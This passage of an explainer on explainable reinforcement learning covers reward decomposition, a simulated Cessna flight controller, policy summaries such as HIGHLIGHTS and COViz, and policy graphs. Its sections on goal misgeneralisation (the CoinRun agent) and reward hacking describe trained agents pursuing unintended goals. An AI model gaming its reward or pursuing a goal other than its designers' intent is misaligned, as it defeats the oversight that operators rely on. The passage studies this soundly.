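Juozapaitis and colleagues call the resulting list a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. Positive bars show reasons for the chosen action, and negative bars show reasons against it.

Such a chart is hard to read when there are many reward types, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. It starts from the total disadvantage of the chosen action, $d$, and looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs it:

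$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|, \qquad \text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \ \text{ such that } \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

Suppose the drone can reach a customer over a park or along a road, and it flies over the park. Compared with the road, the park route is worth +5 for prompt delivery, +2 for battery use, −3 for noise and −1 for wind. The disadvantages total 4, so the +5 is enough to outweigh them. The explanation therefore leaves out the battery saving and is that prompt delivery outweighs the noise and the wind.

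A companion set, $\text{MSX}^-$, shows why the explanation needs every advantage it lists. The program leaves out the smallest advantage in $\text{MSX}^+$, adds up the rest to get $v$, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds $v$:

$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c - \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c, \qquad \text{MSX}^- = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \ \text{ such that } \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$$

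With only one advantage on the list, $v$ is 0 and either disadvantage would be enough. The definition then picks the larger, which is the noise. If the noise counted −5 instead of −3, the disadvantages would total 6 and the explanation would need both advantages, which add up to 7. $v$ would then be 5, which the noise equals but does not exceed, so the wind must be included too. The minimal explanation would contain all four parts, making it no shorter than the full list.

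An operator who reads only "prompt delivery" may conclude that the battery played no role. The difference in reward between two routes also doesn't show how good either one is, since two good routes or two terrible ones could differ by +5.

### Learning the parts correctly

An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, trains a separate learner for each type of reward and adds up the results. Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this can fail. In a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster, their agent reached the square directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. The value for gold was calculated as if the agent would go for the gold next, and the value for treasure as if it would go for the treasure. Taking the treasure ends the game, so the agent could not do both, but the sum included both rewards as long as the agent put off the choice.

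Their own method works out the best next action for all the parts together and uses it to update each of them:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{b} \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s',b), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)$$

The arrow means that training moves the left side towards the right side. They prove that each part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy if the program stores every value in a table and the usual conditions for this kind of learning hold. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in the grid world, where they could calculate the true values, the network version, drDQN, came very close to those values.

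Splitting the reward also exposed a problem in Lunar Lander, a standard test in which an agent lands a small spacecraft. Its designers had added shaping rewards, which guide learning by rewarding things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. The charts showed that these shaping rewards settled almost every decision and that the rewards for landing and crashing hardly counted, although one would expect the crash penalty to matter most near the pad. An engineer who saw only total Q-values, or only safe landings, would have had no reason to suspect this.

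### A business jet in simulation

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* (Lemos, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applied the method to a simulated Cessna Citation 500. The aircraft model covers only longitudinal motion (pitch, speed and height). It is a linear approximation around level flight at 2,000 metres and 90 metres per second, without wind or turbulence. Twenty times a second, the controller moves the elevator, the control surface that pitches the aircraft, up or down by 0.1 degrees or leaves it where it is.

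The controller has to follow a changing target for the pitch angle $\theta$, keep the passengers comfortable and stay above a minimum altitude. Comfort depends on the load factor $n$, which is about 1 g in level flight. The three rewards at each step are:

$$r_\theta = -\min\left(\frac{|\theta_{\text{error}}|}{30^\circ},\, 1\right)$$

$$r_n = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } 0.7\,g \le n \le 1.3\,g \\ -0.3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_h = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } h \ge 1900\ \text{m} \\ -0.6 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

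Learning was unstable with these rewards, so Lemos multiplied all three by ten at altitudes of 1,915 metres and above.

In the first test flight, the target required the nose to drop steeply. After 2.5 seconds the load factor had fallen to its lower limit of 0.7 g, and the controller held the elevator still. The Q-values for the three actions looked almost the same on a chart, but the differences between them were easier to interpret. Lowering the nose faster would have lost more in comfort than it gained in tracking, and easing off would have lost more in tracking than it gained in comfort. The controller was lowering the nose about as fast as the comfort limit allowed.

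In the second flight, following the target all the way would have taken the aircraft below 1,900 metres. At 18.6 seconds the altitude part already favoured raising the nose, but the tracking part was larger. At 20.6 seconds the altitude part was larger, and the aircraft began to pull up. This trade-off would explain to a pilot why the aircraft had not pulled up sooner.

The charts also revealed mistakes. At 12 seconds in the first flight, the load factor was about 1 g, far from any limit, yet the load-factor part decided the elevator movement and the aircraft drifted slightly off its target. An ordinary controller, trained with the standard DQN algorithm and without the decomposition, drifted similarly, but operators could not see why. At 4.2 seconds, the altitude part counted in favour of lowering the nose, towards the limit it was supposed to keep the aircraft from crossing, although it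 was too small to decide the action. Lemos suspects that the penalties are too abrupt, because they jump from zero to their full size at the limit, and that a better learning algorithm would also help.

The controller adds up the three values and takes the action with the highest total, so the chart shows the actual numbers behind the choice, which a surrogate only approximates. But each number is also a forecast and can be wrong. At 12 seconds, the chart showed why the elevator moved, but its forecast of a bump for the passengers was wrong. A developer could use the chart to find the network that needed work, whereas an operator might have prepared for the bump.

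Charts of single moments give little information about a whole manoeuvre, so Lemos added a summary called the dominant reward explanation. For every moment in a stretch of flight, a program computes $\text{MSX}^+$ for the chosen action against each alternative and counts how often each part of the reward appears in these sets. Five seconds of flight yield 200 sets. The counts showed that the altitude part gained influence during the pull-up, as it should. The comfort part also had a large influence afterwards, when the load factor was far from its limits, which suggests that the controller had not fully learned the task. The method counts a barely decisive reason the same as an overwhelming one, so a high count does not mean that the choice of action mattered much.

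Over 25 training runs each, the decomposed and ordinary controllers ended with the same average reward per episode. The decomposed one took almost three times as long to train because it has three networks instead of one. No pilots took part, so the claim that the explanations would help them rests on Lemos's own reading of the charts. The aircraft model is also accurate only near the flight condition it came from. The charts don't show which measurements produced each value, which is a question for feature attribution methods.

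Many existing controllers have only a single combined reward. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a prompt for making a language model rewrite a controller's reward code so that it returns separate parts, each with a short name. Engineers can check whether the parts add up to the original reward, but they still have to estimate a Q-value for each part under the existing policy. They also need to check the names, because an operator will take each name as the meaning of its bar.

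### What 124 people made of the bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, though 97 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games. The agent played a simple strategy game, attacking one of four map areas at each of 14 decision points. Its reward had six parts, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

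One group saw only the game and the score. A second also saw the reward bars, a third also saw saliency maps, and a fourth saw both the bars and the maps. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values. At each decision point, the participants predicted the agent's next attack before they saw the action and their group's explanation. At the end, they wrote down how the agent made decisions, and the researchers marked their answers against a list of correct concepts.

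People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group, who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither kind of explanation alone produced a significant improvement over the control group. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

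Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy losses from hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. The researchers traced this to the learning algorithm, a version of SARSA, which estimates the value of a policy that still makes random exploratory moves. The agent had sometimes attacked friendly forts at random during training, but it had since stopped exploring, so the predicted losses would not happen. Juozapaitis and colleagues give this weakness as a reason for preferring their own algorithm.

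The predictions were less encouraging, as their accuracy depended heavily on the situation and did not improve over the session. At three decision points, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with neither did best. Some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen, while people with neither guessed correctly using simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both explanations also accounted for 63 per cent of the timeouts, although everyone had at least eight minutes per decision. An operator who may have to take over from a controller needs to predict its actions in far less time. The study therefore offers little support for putting reward bars on a cockpit display for that purpose, though it does support using them in training or in a review after a flight.

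### Working out the reward from examples

People can also learn a controller's priorities by watching it. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, had a program choose which examples to show. Their opening example is a passenger in a self-driving car that suddenly brakes to merge behind another vehicle. Someone who knew that the car prioritizes safety far above speed would have expected the braking. An hour on an empty motorway would not have taught the passenger this, because cautious and aggressive cars drive alike when there is no traffic nearby.

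The car's reward is a weighted sum of features, $R_\theta = \theta^\top \phi$. Here $\theta$ stands for a list of weights and $\phi$ for features such as distance to the other car, acceleration and turning. The program treats the observer as someone who starts with a range of possible weights and revises their probabilities after each example drive $\xi_i$:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

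It then picks the traffic situations that should make the true weights most probable. The choice depends on how precisely people are assumed to reason. A perfect observer could rule out every wrong set of weights from one drive, because the best path for any other weights would differ at least slightly. Real people cannot see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried several models of an imperfect observer. In the most successful one, the observer rejects a set of weights only if its best path lies visibly far from the path on the screen.

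Participants recruited online saw examples from a simulator with three lanes and one other car. In six new situations, they picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence. The score was the confidence rating, counted as negative if the answer was wrong. Examples chosen for the imperfect observer led to better scores than the single example chosen for a perfect observer (p = 0.025), but not significantly better scores than eight random examples (p = 0.23).

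The reason was overgeneralisation. People who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to think that it always merged in front. They did worse on the missing case than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues changed the program to include each kind of manoeuvre, and its examples then worked better than random ones (p = 0.049). That result is borderline, and they acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of comparisons. The benefit of covering each type of situation is better supported, because scores on a type correlated strongly with the number of helpful examples of it (r = 0.83), whereas the total number of examples did not matter.

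### A controller that pursues something else

Huang and colleagues assume that the car drives optimally for its reward. Reward bars depend on a related assumption, that the value under each label tracks what the label describes. A trained policy can violate both assumptions.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, an agent for a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it had learned to go right, so it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

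They call this goal misgeneralisation: in a new environment the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different reward, $R'$, from the one it was trained on, $R$. Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent's reward in the new environment must be low, and its path $\tau$ must be more probable for something pursuing a goal than for something that is not:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

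The left side averages over possible goals, and the right side averages over policies that have no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location was rated goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999, while an agent that got stuck was given a probability of 0.07. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does not specify what counts as "low".

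The CoinRun reward has a simple, accurate description ("10 points for the coin"), but that description would lead an operator to predict the wrong behavior. Reward bars would probably not help. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, and found that its estimates were much higher at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. A bar labeled "coin" would therefore have grown as the agent approached the wall.

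The actor, the network that chooses the actions, had learned something different from the critic. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. This matters for aircraft because, according to Lemos, most learned flight controllers have separate actors and critics. Charts of a critic's estimates could therefore fail to match the actor's choices. Lemos's own controller chooses actions directly from its Q-values, so its charts cannot differ from its choices in this way.

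Watching the agent is more promising, if the examples come from the right levels. Every run in a training level fits both "get the coin" and "go right", so watching even a thousand of them would not help an observer decide between the two. The observer could decide after seeing the agent run past a coin in the middle of a level just once. But the program by Huang and colleagues would not find that run, because it computes the best behaviour for the stated reward. Someone would have to record the actual controller.

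### Whether the problem persists

More varied training often fixes the CoinRun agent's failure. The agent improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of the original failure, and also reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it everywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without any reward information there, and went for the coin.

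These fixes depend on knowing, or finding by chance, the situations that distinguish the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why including a few such situations in training may not be enough. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that 1 per cent of training levels distinguish the goals. A policy that fails in all of those levels, and only those, loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce that policy. In two of the paper's three maze games, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the right one, while in the third, 1 per cent was enough.

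They also tried training methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, then train it on those. In a maze where the cheese usually lay in one corner, all of these methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were telling. But in a game with keys and chests, one did worse than standard training because it misjudged the best possible score. More generally, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that training in an environment that fits two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

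Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked what determines the goal an agent learns. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, most of them on one object and then another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 combinations, including colours and shapes it had never seen. A simple ranking of the objects, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the others. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and agents still favoured features of their first target after training on the second.

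Two controllers with the same current reward can therefore behave differently in a new situation because of what they learned earlier, and an explanation of the current reward leaves this out. The experiments used one type of network, one learning algorithm and simple mazes, so the particular preferences may not carry over to aircraft. But engineers who retrain a controller for a new job would be wise to keep a record of its earlier rewards.

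### When the reward itself is wrong

A policy can also optimize its reward without doing what its designers wanted, because the reward did not match their intent. Researchers call exploiting this gap reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* cites a formal definition, under which a stand-in for the true reward is hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is better under the true reward. Designers therefore have to distinguish between the intended task, the reward and the learned goal.

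| What went wrong | Score on the written reward | Use of an accurate account of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The reward differs from the intended task | High | Predicts the behaviour and can expose the mistake |
| The learned goal differs from the reward | Low in new situations | Predicts the wrong behaviour |

Langosco and colleagues draw the same distinction between the scores. Engineers can apply it by logging the reward in situations where the controller doesn't do what they wanted. If the reward is high, they should rewrite it. If it is low and the controller is clearly competent, they should train it in more varied situations rather than rewrite a reward that is already correct.

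Even practitioners find it hard to spot a bad reward function by reading it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a study in which practitioners had to choose the reward function that would produce the better policy. When they saw only the functions, 55 per cent did no better than chance. The average success rate rose from 0.65 to 0.93 when they also saw a measure of how well each function agreed with a person's ranking of example behaviours.

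The reward for the Cessna shows how easily such a gap can arise. All three parts are penalties, and they are ten times as large above 1,915 metres. For a pitch error of 3 degrees, the controller loses 1 point per step at 1,920 metres but only 0.1 at 1,910. Whenever the aircraft cannot match its target angle, the controller therefore loses fewer points by flying just above the altitude limit than well clear of it. In the second test flight, it stayed close to the limit. Lemos attributes this to the pitch penalty, but the multiplier may have contributed. On a chart, the effect would appear under pitch tracking, where few people would look for a preference about altitude.

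The label "altitude safety" could also mislead. It refers to a fixed limit of 1,900 metres, and the controller receives no information about the ground. A pilot would probably take the label to mean clearance from terrain, and that mistake would be fatal over a 2,000-metre plateau.

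## Policy: showing people an agent's most important moments

Watching a controller is a natural way to learn its policy, but most of its behavior is routine. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. A viewer who stops early may miss the one important minute. The paper's algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, looks for the moments when the choice of action makes the most difference and turns them into a few short clips, a selection researchers call a policy summary.

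### How the algorithm picks its clips

The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst Q-value in it:

$$I(s) = \max_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

If two turns lead to the same arrival time, the car's choice hardly matters, so the gap is small. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so the gap there is large. For the delivery drone halfway along its route, flying on was worth 60 points and turning back −10, which gives an importance of 70. Saulières traces the idea to work by Clouse in 1996.

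HIGHLIGHTS builds the summary while the agent plays in simulation. It keeps the most recent 40 states in memory and computes the importance of each new one. If the summary has fewer than five clips, HIGHLIGHTS adds a clip of the new state. Once there are five, it adds a clip only if the new state is more important than the least important one in the summary, whose clip it replaces. Recording continues for ten more states, so the viewer sees what led up to the moment and a little of what followed. To prevent overlaps, HIGHLIGHTS doesn't start another clip until 50 states have passed, so a state 20 steps later gets no clip of its own, however important it is. The five clips that remain after 50 simulated games are the summary.

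A viewer would learn little more from five narrow escapes from the same danger than from one. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state only with the most similar state in the summary. Suppose a full summary contains an escape with an importance of 90, and its least important clip shows the agent eating, with an importance of 40. Under the basic rule, a second escape with an importance of 80 would replace the eating clip. The variant instead compares the second escape with the first and leaves it out because it is less important, so the summary still shows both kinds of behaviour. The designer has to define how similarity is measured, for example by the distance between two lists of features.

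### The Pac-Man study

Amir and Amir trained three agents to play a version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase it. The agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Everyone saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, summaries made of random clips, and summaries made of the first clips of play.

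The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of practice. The two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary. People could easily tell the best agent from the worst even with random clips, but the first clips misled them, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early in the game and looked reckless.

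A second experiment, with 48 people, tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. When participants compared the two weaker agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version. Participants often mentioned that the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary showed the weakest agent being caught by a ghost. The basic version had done better on this pair in the first experiment than in the second, but the difference between the two versions remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the data.

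### Adding saliency maps

A clip shows what the agent does but not which parts of the screen influenced it. Huber, Weitz and colleagues therefore laid saliency maps over the clips in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021). Their method divides an action's Q-value among the pixels by passing it back through the network layer by layer. The shares add up to the original Q-value, and the map colours the pixels with the largest shares green.

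Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One had the normal reward, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. They divided 133 Mechanical Turk workers into four groups. The participants named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose the better player from each pair.

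| Clips | Saliency maps | Better agent chosen | Score for naming objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw only random clips chose the better agent about half the time, as they would have by guessing. Showing selected clips instead of random ones made a significant difference in every comparison except the choice of agent among people who also had maps. Adding maps made no significant difference in any comparison. The most encouraging result for maps was in the written descriptions, where people who saw selected clips scored an average of 1.50 without maps and 2.13 with them (p = 0.088).

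Few participants seem to have used the maps, since fewer than a third of their explanations mentioned the green areas. The maps were also easy to misread. Spread-out green areas meant that an agent had not yet learned what was important, but some people in pilot studies thought they meant the agent was good, because it seemed to consider more information. Participants who had studied or researched AI chose better with maps than without, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

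*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) added reward bars to HIGHLIGHTS clips. People performed better with the bars and clips together than with clips alone, according to Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*.

### Showing the action not taken

Amitai, Septon and Amir wanted people to see what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. At every step of a simulated motorway drive, their program, COViz, saves the situation and simulates seven steps in which the car takes its second-best action and then follows the policy again. COViz then returns to the saved situation and continues the original drive. In the video, a red rectangle splits off from the agent's green car and follows the alternative path.

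The gap between Q-values turned out to be a poor way to choose these clips. In the states with large gaps, the policy steered straight back to its original path after the forced action, so the two futures looked almost the same. COViz instead compares the values of the states in which the two paths end:

$$I(s_i) = \left|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

$V$ is the agent's own estimate of future reward, $p$ marks the actual path, $q$ the alternative, and $k$ is the number of steps.

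The researchers trained three cars, each with different rewards for driving fast, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants from Mechanical Turk watched four scenarios per car and judged which of two rewards had more influence on the car's driving. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people each saw COViz, reward bars and the two combined.

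| Explanation | Share correct, first study | Share correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Combining COViz with reward bars was significantly better than using either alone in both studies. The combination always came last in the second study, so practice may have helped, a problem the first study did not have. Amitai and colleagues describe COViz and reward bars as better than random even when used alone. But if people could choose only between the two rewards in the question, random guessing would score 0.5, and only the combination scored higher.

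### Dangers the agent underestimates

HIGHLIGHTS calculates importance from the agent's own Q-values, so errors in those values can make the summary omit the behaviour they cause. The drone that associated water with low value estimated the value of flying on at the river as −30 instead of 60, and of turning back as −10. The river's importance score would therefore be 20 instead of 70. If the summary included only clips scoring above 50, it would leave out the river, the one place where the drone misbehaves.

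Underestimating a danger is worse than being needlessly cautious. If no training flight came near a power line, the drone's Q-values for flying over the line and flying into it might be almost equal, giving that moment an importance near zero. The operator would see five competent manoeuvres from other parts of the route and might reasonably conclude that the drone handles obstacles well.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people consider important. They suggest that the weaker agents' less accurate Q-values may be part of the reason participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best agent. They propose combining the importance scores of several agents. They also warn that measuring importance by the gap between the best and worst actions may make little sense when there are many possible actions. For instance,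 a car can swerve into the barrier at any time, so the gap would be large even on an empty road.

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that clips with the largest gaps show an agent's best performance, and adds criteria meant to show its limitations too. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* lists several kinds of moments that could be shown: situations the agent visits often or rarely, those in which it is confident or indecisive, and states whose value is higher or lower than that of their neighbours. Apart from the visit counts, these measures still depend on what the agent has learned, so a drone that confidently flies towards a power line would not be identified as indecisive.

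A second agent can provide a more independent check. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that a strong and a weak agent may have similar HIGHLIGHTS summaries if they act alike in the most important states, so its method shows states in which the two agents choose different actions. If the first agent flies toward a power line, a second agent that trained near power lines would turn away, and the disagreement could reveal the first agent's mistake. Two agents with the same gap in their training might both fly into the line, and the comparison would then miss the mistake. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) extends such comparisons to robots that do not choose from a fixed list of actions.

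Even a well-chosen summary gives a false impression of how often things happen, because its clips are unusual by design. Amir and Amir want summaries to convey how likely each situation is. A certifier could use a clip of a failure as proof that the failure is possible, but could learn little about the failure rate from five clips of success.

### Letting the user search

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people ask for the clips they want to see, rather than improving the automatic choice. The system first records many runs of the agent. A specialist defines simple conditions that a program can check in each frame, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". The user then uses menus to pick a starting condition, an ending condition and any constraint on what happens between them. In the motorway simulation, the menus allow 30,000 different queries.

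The system translates the query into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "eventually in lane 4". It then turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that checks a recording frame by frame for a match. The search runs forwards until it finds where a matching clip ends, then backwards to find where the clip begins. The search takes about a fifth of a second on average.

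In a first study, the researchers recruited 40 people online and excluded two who finished unusually quickly. The participants matched queries to videos and descriptions, choosing from four answers each time. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent of answers were correct. This is evidence that the participants understood the menus, but not that they understood the car.

In the second study, thirteen graduate students, all of whom had taken a course in AI or machine learning, had to identify what triggered a fault in a car's behaviour. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then started trying to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT and five browsed 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They could score up to three points for identifying the trigger.

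| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after two example videos | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger in the final answer | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Average number of videos watched in the last task | 30 | 47.2 |

The students using ASQ-IT could test a suspicion by asking for the trigger and then for similar situations without it, while those using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had to wait for a relevant clip to turn up. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV students also complained that the clips lacked context, because the algorithm tended to select moments close to a crash and did not necessarily include the trigger.

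The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and the scoring exaggerates the change. A student could earn two points at first by listing the right trigger among several guesses. The final answer allowed only one guess, so a two-point score had to rise or fall. Three of the five students in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group started with two points, compared with one of the eight in the ASQ-IT group.

Searching can show how the agent flies near the power line only if somebody thinks to look for one, the menus include it and the recordings contain a flight near it. Participants in the first study wanted to ask about speed, distance and emergency vehicles, which the menus didn't cover. An empty result could mean that the agent avoids a situation or that the situation never arose. Amitai, Amir and Avni suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for an overview, then searching for particular behaviour.

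### Drawing the policy as a graph

Clips leave viewers to work out the general pattern themselves. CAPS, the program presented in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023), draws the pattern as a diagram instead. It groups similar states from fewer than 500 recorded steps and draws each group as a circle. Arrows show the agent's actions and the probability of reaching each of the other groups. The program labels the circles with phrases supplied by users, such as "car on the right". More circles would make the diagram more accurate but harder to read, so the program looks for a compromise.

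Liu and colleagues tested the graphs on 163 Mechanical Turk workers with Mountain Car, a simulation in which the agent's moves are often counter-intuitive. Each worker saw one still picture and had to find the matching circle, then learned the right answer and predicted the agent's next action. With a CAPS graph, 87 per cent predicted correctly, compared with 47 per cent for the best competing graph and 3 per cent without a graph. The competing graphs had no written labels, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the labels and how much from the grouping. Seventy per cent of people with CAPS got both questions right, although the abstract gives 80 per cent.

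Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, add estimates of reward and risk to each circle. They train two extra networks for a policy that is already finished. One estimates future reward and the other the future cost of breaking safety constraints:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t'-t}\, c(s_{t'},a_{t'}) \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

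Here $c$ is the cost of a violation, such as hitting a wall. The program averages these values over the states in each circle. Because the risk network learns from recorded violations rather than the agent's Q-values, it can flag a danger that the agent underestimates. But the recordings have to contain such violations, so the network would miss a power line that no flight has come near.

Developers can use the graph to find weak points. Shefin and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal without collisions and then forced harmful actions on it in high-risk states. An attack rate of 50 per cent reduced its safety by about 72 per cent. They then added a separate safety policy that takes over when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The graph marks each arrow as a task decision or a safety decision, depending on which policy usually makes it.

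The graphs are not very faithful to the agents. For the original agent, the action in the graph matched the real one 63.4 per cent of the time. For agents with safety measures, it matched only 31.7 to 34.25 per cent of the time, so an operator who relied on the graph would expect the wrong action about two times in three. According to the paper's introduction, the error in the risk estimates is below 33.5 per cent, but the paper's results show errors of 33.2 to 62.8 per cent.

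In the user study, 270 students and online participants watched videos of the agent and saw local risk and reward estimates, a CAPS graph, or both combined in xSRL. They answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct, agent without safety measures | Correct, agent with safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Local estimates | 48.14% | 68.88% |
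| CAPS graph | 60.37% | 73.7% |
| xSRL | 60.37% | 77.4% |

The graph helped more than the local estimates. Adding the estimates to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agent and raised the score by less than four points for the protected ones, an increase that could easily be due to chance with 90 people per explanation.

### What the user studies measured

All these studies look for evidence that people understand the agent, but they set people different tasks.

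| Task | Studies | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Liu and colleagues; Shefin and colleagues | Online workers; students |
| Choose the better or safer agent | Amir and Amir; Huber and colleagues; Shefin and colleagues | Online workers; students |
| Work out what the agent values | Huber and colleagues; Amitai, Septon and Amir | Online workers |
| Find a fault | Amitai, Amir and Avni | Graduate students with some AI training |

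An explanation that helps people with one task may not help them with another. In one part of the xSRL study, people who saw only local estimates answered 74.44 per cent of the questions about a protected agent correctly, but only 40 per cent of them picked it as safer than the unprotected version. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people choose between Pac-Man agents but did little to help the graduate students confirm what triggered the car's fault. In the "mere mortals" study, people with reward bars and saliency maps described an agent better but did not predict its actions better.

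Stated opinions are an even less reliable guide. In the second COViz study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination of video and reward bars last, although they did best with it. In the first study, people who saw only clips had the lowest share of correct answers and the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant. Amir and Amir found that people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips in the medium-difficulty comparison but were no more confident. They suspect that viewers of a short summary feel confident because they do not know what it left out, and the same may be true of operators who watch only a few clips.

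Almost none of these studies asked directly about trust. Huber and colleagues inferred it from which agent people chose to play on their behalf. With this measure, an explanation doesn't score well for making a bad agent look good. But only a few cents depended on the choice, far less than is at stake when an operator decides to leave an aircraft under automatic control.

None of the participants were trained operators of the system they judged. Most were laypeople looking at games or simple traffic scenes, and lacked the expertise and habits that researchers have to account for when they test professional air traffic controllers. People with a CAPS graph spent almost two minutes on average on the two questions, and the 20 slowest were right about the next action more than 90 per cent of the time. An operator could study such a graph before a shift, but would rarely have two minutes to consult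 it when a drone turns round in mid-flight.

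## Policy: replacing a neural network with a decision tree

A policy graph describes an agent, but the agent's neural network still chooses the actions. Engineers can instead replace the network with a model they can read, usually a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as "Is the charge below 30 per cent?" Each answer leads to another question or to an action. The questions and actions are the tree's nodes, and the action nodes are called leaves.

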